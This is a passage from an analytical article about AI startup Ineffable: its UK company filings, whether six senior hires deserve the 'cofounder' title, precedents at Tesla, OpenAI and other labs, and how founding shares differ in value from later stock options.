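The company seems to have begun with one ordinary share. The source for this, *AlphaGo architect David Silver launches new AI startup*, needs some caution because it is a post by AI CERTs, a business that sells AI training certificates. If it is right, whoever held the share, presumably Rose, owned the whole company. He could have given Silver control by transferring the share or by having the company issue Silver many more. By about the end of May, the register showed a single owner with at least 75%, resident in the United Kingdom. This was almost certainly Silver,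 since Rose is Canadian and the longer-serving of the two directors gave Canada as his country of residence.

Rose is a quantum physicist who has started or run technology companies for more than 25 years. *Former Sanctuary AI CEO Geordie Rose is taking a walk, literally* (Look, 2025) describes his career. In 1999 he cofounded D-Wave, which sold quantum computers to NASA and Google. He then ran Kindred, an AI start-up that the online grocer Ocado bought in 2020, and Sanctuary AI, a Vancouver company that makes humanoid robots. Sanctuary's board removed him as chief executive in November 2024 without giving a public reason.

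Two months later Rose told Look that he might be finished with early-stage start-ups. He was planning to spend a year walking 8,000 kilometres across Canada, and to work on a quantum computing project as its only permanent employee, with no plans to hire anyone else. These plans fit the explanation Ineffable's spokesperson gave Kahn, that Rose is a friend of Silver's who helped him get the company running and then became an adviser. They would leave little time to help run a large laboratory in London.

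Rose doesn't appear to dispute this. On LinkedIn and his website he calls himself a "founding advisor", which suggests he was involved from the start but not as a founder. How much he did is unknown. He has worked on AI for years, so he could have contributed ideas in addition to signing.

Neither man has explained why Silver didn't register the company himself. The most likely reason is that Silver was still a DeepMind employee on sabbatical, and contracts for senior staff usually restrict them from running another business. The company also had to exist before Flying Fish could invest in it around the end of 2025.

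### What British law records

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, one or more people form a company by putting their names to a memorandum of association, a short statement that they wish to form it and will become its members. The law calls these people subscribers, and if the company has shares, each must take at least one. Nobody can become a subscriber after incorporation, according to the company registration agent Rapid Formations. If Ineffable began with one share, it had only one subscriber.

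A director helps run the company and may join or leave at any time. A person with significant control has real power over the company, whether or not they are a director. The British government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025) gives the main tests: holding more than 25% of the shares or more than 25% of the votes, or having the right to appoint or remove most of the board. Companies report large holdings in bands (over 25% and up to 50%, between 50% and 75%, and 75% or more), so the register doesn't show exact figures.

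At most three people can each own over a quarter of a company, and most cofounders of a heavily funded start-up own much less. Someone with 5% of Ineffable would have had shares worth $255 million at the April valuation without appearing on this part of the register.

Company filings do not record who is a cofounder. The official guide *Life of a company (event driven filings)* tells directors to report changes of directors, new shares and changes in significant control, but there is no form for adding a founder. A company that gives false information about who controls it, without a reasonable excuse, commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Calling someone a cofounder on LinkedIn does not break this rule, though it could cause legal trouble if somebody used the title to deceive an investor.

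The nearest legal equivalent to a founder is a company's subscriber, and Ineffable's was Rose, not Silver. Yet almost everyone regards Silver as a founder. Sovereign AI wrote in April that he founded the company, and Lightspeed's portfolio page lists him as "Founder & CEO". So the register can't rule out the six as cofounders, because it would rule out Silver too.

The company's founding date is uncertain. Lightspeed gives 2025, the year the company was registered, while Sequoia's page on it gives 2026, the year Silver took over. If 2026 is right, the people who had joined by April did so within four months of the founding.

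### The case that the title is inflated

The Next Web argues that the title works as a form of pay. Shares and status both help draw researchers from one laboratory to another, and "a founding credit costs less than cash". The title also helps with later hiring, since candidates can see that people who join early become founders. This is The Next Web's own reading of the hires, and it has no inside information about what anyone was promised.

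The order of events gives this some support. When the company introduced itself in April, Silver was the only person its backers called a founder. Lightspeed captioned his photograph "Ineffable founder, David Silver" and described everyone else as people he had assembled. In May Tech.eu still described Czarnecki as "not a founder". By September he was a cofounder, although as far as outsiders can tell, his part in the company's history had not changed.

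Gorham's description also changed. In April, GeekWire reported that Gorham was part of the "founding team", which usually means the first employees and is a weaker claim than "cofounder".

These descriptions don't prove that Ineffable invented the title in the summer. Investors often name only the most famous founder, and Tech.eu may have had no better information. Silver could have promised the title privately early in the year and let people announce it when they were ready. But all six had changed their profiles by early September, and the company supplied a group photograph, so the announcement looks planned.

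Employers do hand out titles for reasons unrelated to the work. American law lets a company avoid paying overtime to managers whose salary is above a fixed threshold. *Too Many Managers* (2023), a study of American job advertisements by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Bugra Ozel, found an almost fivefold increase in advertisements for salaried jobs with managerial titles just around that threshold. Some titles were absurd, such as "Director of First Impressions" for a front-desk assistant. The researchers estimated that companies avoided about 13.5% of overtime expenses for each such manager they hired.

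Those employers had a legal reason for the titles, but "cofounder" has no legal effect. The study also concerned low-paid workers with little bargaining power, while the six at Ineffable could all have found other good jobs. The study does show that companies will inflate job titles when they benefit from it. That makes The Next Web's suspicion reasonable but doesn't confirm it.

In 1983 the psychologists Jerald Greenberg and Suzyn Ornstein reported an experiment that bears more directly on whether a title can replace pay. They hired students to proofread, then asked them to take on extra duties for no extra money. Some also received a grander job title. Students who believed they had earned the title kept up their work and felt fairly paid. Those who got it for no apparent reason worked harder at first, but their performance later fell sharply.

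Although a few hours of proofreading is very different from a career in AI research, the experiment suggests that people value a title more when they think they deserve it. Ineffable's six have better grounds for thinking so than a student who became a "senior proofreader" by chance.

The Next Web doesn't discuss how the practice might hurt Silver. The title is valuable partly because few people have it, so each new cofounder makes it worth a little less to the others. It could also help people leave, because a researcher who wants to start a company will probably find it easier to raise money as a cofounder of Ineffable than as a former employee.

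### The case that it fits

Nobody at Ineffable has publicly defended the title, but a defence isn't hard to make. Registering a company in Britain takes a short form and a small fee. To become a business, Ineffable also needed a plan, people able to carry it out, and money. Someone who helped supply any of these before the company was established could reasonably claim to have helped found it.

Investors valued Ineffable at $4 billion when it had no product, which supports this argument. Lightspeed wrote that Silver's colleagues "matter as much as the research arc behind him". Lightspeed had good reason to praise a company it had just invested in, and Silver alone might have raised almost as much. But Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh were already on the leadership team when the company announced the round. If Lightspeed meant what it wrote, they were part of what the investors paid for, unlike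 ordinary employees, who join after others have established what the company is worth.

Gorham has a different claim. If Frank Chang of Flying Fish is right, she helped plan the company before it had any money. That is a founder's work, and none of the other five is known to have been involved as early. However, good venture investors discuss goals, strategy and recruiting with most of the people they back. Chang took part in the same discussions with Silver, and nobody calls him a cofounder. Unlike Chang, Gorham left the firm to work for Ineffable.

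The claim is weakest for Apps and Laterre, because no known public record places either at the company before September. If they arrived in the summer, they joined a business that already had $1.1 billion, a leadership team, and agreements with Nvidia and Google. They may have advised Silver long before that, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The seed round is a better cutoff for the title of cofounder than the first product or published result. Ineffable had neither of those in the summer, but if that meant it was still being founded, a company that took ten years to produce its first result could go on appointing cofounders for ten years. People who joined before the seed round risked the company never getting started, whereas later recruits could count on a salary for several years even if they doubted Silver's method. By that standard the title suits Silver, probably suits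 Gorham, Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh, and is doubtful for the other two unless they were involved earlier than anyone has reported.

The Next Web treated all six alike, and its article would have been stronger if it had asked which of them deserved the title.

### How other companies have used the word

The best-known dispute over the word was at the electric car maker Tesla. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated the company in July 2003. Elon Musk led its first large investment round in early 2004 and became its chairman. Tesla later pushed Eberhard out, and in 2009 he sued Musk, asking the court, among other things, to declare him and Tarpenning the only founders. The judge struck out that claim, and the two sides settled that September. Under the settlement, Eberhard, Tarpenning, Musk, Ian Wright and JB Straubel could all call themselves cofounders.

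Three of those five had not incorporated the company, and one of the three had come in as its main investor. This is a precedent for giving the title to people who arrived within the first year or so, including someone who, like Gorham, came from the investors' side (though Musk put in millions of dollars of his own money, while Gorham worked for a fund). But the parties settled the matter by agreement, so no court decided what a founder is, and the result doesn't bind any other company.

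Eberhard had incorporated his company and wanted to keep others from sharing the title. Rose also registered his company, but he has apparently been content to go without the title.

OpenAI used the term broadly from its first day. Its December 2015 announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, named Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven "other founding members", most of them research scientists and engineers. Sam Altman and Musk were co-chairs. Reporters have since called most of these eleven people cofounders, including some who stayed only a short time. A long list of founders that includes many researchers is therefore not new in AI. However, OpenAI published its list at launch, while Ineffable's six became known as cofounders more than four months after their company launched.

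Recursive Superintelligence is the closest match to Ineffable in age and valuation. It had fewer than 30 employees in May 2026, according to The Next Web, so its eight founders made up more than a quarter of the staff. Ineffable has seven founders, including Silver, who would make up 14% to 35% of the staff on FutureSearch's estimate of 20 to 50 employees. Compared with Recursive, Ineffable hasn't given out the title especially freely. Recursive also has a well-known adviser it doesn't count as a founder, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

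Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab had at least two grades of early staff: cofounders, such as Barret Zoph, and a founding team that included Sam Schoenholz. If Ineffable makes the same distinction, Gorham moved up from the founding team to cofounder between April and September.

Judging by these companies, "cofounder" now seems to cover most of the senior people who join an AI laboratory near its beginning. Ineffable's use of the word is unusual mainly in its timing. The word will mislead readers who take it to mean someone who thought of the company and started it, because everything publicly known about the idea for Ineffable points to Silver as its source.

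### Founders and their shares

A founder's title also doesn't show how much of the company they own. *The First Deal* (Thomas Hellmann and Noam Wasserman, 2017) uses survey data on 1,367 founders of 511 young companies. Only about a third of the teams had divided the shares equally. Equal splits were less likely when members differed in whether they had contributed the idea, started companies before or put in money. When the split was unequal, members who brought more of these tended to get larger shares.

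Teams that split their shares equally also got lower valuations in their first funding round. Hellmann and Wasserman thought this was probably because teams that avoid a difficult negotiation among their own members also do less well with investors, not because of the equal split itself.

Silver supplied Ineffable's central idea and the reputation that attracted its money, so he presumably owns far more of it than any of the six. They might hold about as much stock as senior employees without the title. How much they make will depend much more on when they received their shares, and on what terms, than on being called cofounders.

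A hypothetical example shows how much. Suppose one person receives 0.5% of a new company as founding shares, at a time when the shares cost almost nothing. Another joins just after a funding round at Ineffable's valuation of $5.1 billion and receives options over 0.5%. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price matches the valuation, buying the full 0.5% will cost the second person $25.5 million, however valuable the company becomes. Before tax, and if the company issues no more shares, the two holdings are worth:

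| Value of the company | Founding shares (0.5%) | Options over 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $15 million | nothing |
| $5.1 billion | $25.5 million | nothing |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $24.5 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $224.5 million |

At a $10 billion valuation, the founding shares are worth about twice as much as the options. The person who joined later would need options over 1.02% of the company to make as much. If the valuation never rises above its April level, the options are worthless, but the founding shares are still worth a great deal.

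None of these figures depends on the title. If the first person were an engineer with no special title and the second a "cofounder", the engineer would still end up with $50 million and the cofounder with $24.5 million. At $50 billion the gap is proportionally much smaller, so someone who is very confident in Silver's method has less reason to care which of the two deals they get.

New investment would widen the relative gap between the founding shares and the options. If the company reached $10 billion by selling a fifth of itself to new investors, each 0.5% holding would shrink to 0.4%, and the founding shares would be worth $40 million. The options would cover shares worth the same amount but would still cost $25.5 million to use, leaving $14.5 million. Dilution would therefore reduce the value of the founding shares by a fifth and that of the options by about two-fifths.

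The example makes the options look somewhat worse than they often are. Start-up investors usually buy preference shares, which entitle them to get their money back before anyone else if the company does badly. Staff usually get ordinary shares, which lack that protection and are worth less, so a company can often set the price of its options lower. If the price were set at half the investors' valuation, the options in the table would be worth $37.25 million when the company was valued at $10 billion.

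A company could avoid the problem by giving a late arrival the shares outright, but British tax makes that expensive. An employee who receives shares for less than they are worth normally owes income tax on the difference, at rates of up to 45%. The tax on a gift of $25.5 million in shares could approach $11.5 million, and the employee might not be able to sell any of the shares to pay it. The same 0.5% stake would have incurred almost no tax when the company was worth almost nothing. Anyone who joined Ineffable after April is therefore unlikely to have received a large holding on the terms that the earliest members could have had.

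### Which filings would show what the six own

The most useful document is the company's first confirmation statement, a yearly filing confirming that its public record is correct. The *Companies Act 2006* requires a company whose shares don't trade on a market to deliver information about its shareholders at the same time. According to *Are shares and shareholders on the public register?*, a guide by another registration agent, 1st Formations, the statement lists each shareholder's name, share class and number of shares. Anyone can download it for free. Dividing one person's shares by the total would give their percentage.

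A company must file the statement within 14 days of the end of a 12-month review period, according to Carta's *UK company registers and filings*. Ineffable's first period ended on 18 November 2026, so the statement was due by 2 December unless the company had filed one early. No account of the statement's contents appears to have become public by 5 December.

The list would show which of the six own shares in their own names. It would leave out anyone who holds only options, because option-holders don't become shareholders until they use their options. It would also leave out anyone whose shares are held by a trust or another company, which would be named instead. The company's annual accounts may later give a total for all staff options, but they probably wouldn't name the holders. A new private company has 21 months to file its first accounts, so Ineffable's deadline would be August 2027.

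A company must also report any new shares it issues. Companies House's *Return of allotment of shares* (2026), the required form, covers the class and number of the shares and the amount paid for each, but not the buyers' names. CorpSignals lists three such returns by Ineffable, for shares issued on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May. The first two came before the company announced the seed round. The third is eight pages long and the others are three each, so it may cover the investors' shares, which would probably come in several classes.

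Ordinary shares issued in March for a fraction of a penny would probably be founders' shares, whereas a price close to what the seed investors paid would suggest an ordinary investment. Combined with the names in the confirmation statement, these returns might show which of the six received cheap shares before the round. That would be better evidence of who was treated as a founder than anything on LinkedIn.

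The entry for significant control already allows a rough upper limit on the six's shares. If Silver still held at least 75% of the company after the seed round, and the seed investors held about 21.6%, no more than 3.4% was left for everyone else, including Flying Fish's first investment. Even if the six held all of it, they would average less than 0.6% each, or about $29 million at the April valuation.

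But to keep 75% through the round, Silver would have needed almost 96% beforehand. That would have left very little for a first investor and a senior team who joined before the money arrived. The entry may describe the position before the round, or it may refer to votes instead of shares, since CorpSignals doesn't distinguish between them. If Silver's holding has since fallen below 75%, the company must report the lower band within 14 days of confirming the change. A move to the middle band would leave more room for the six to own substantial stakes, though only the list of shareholders could show whether they do.
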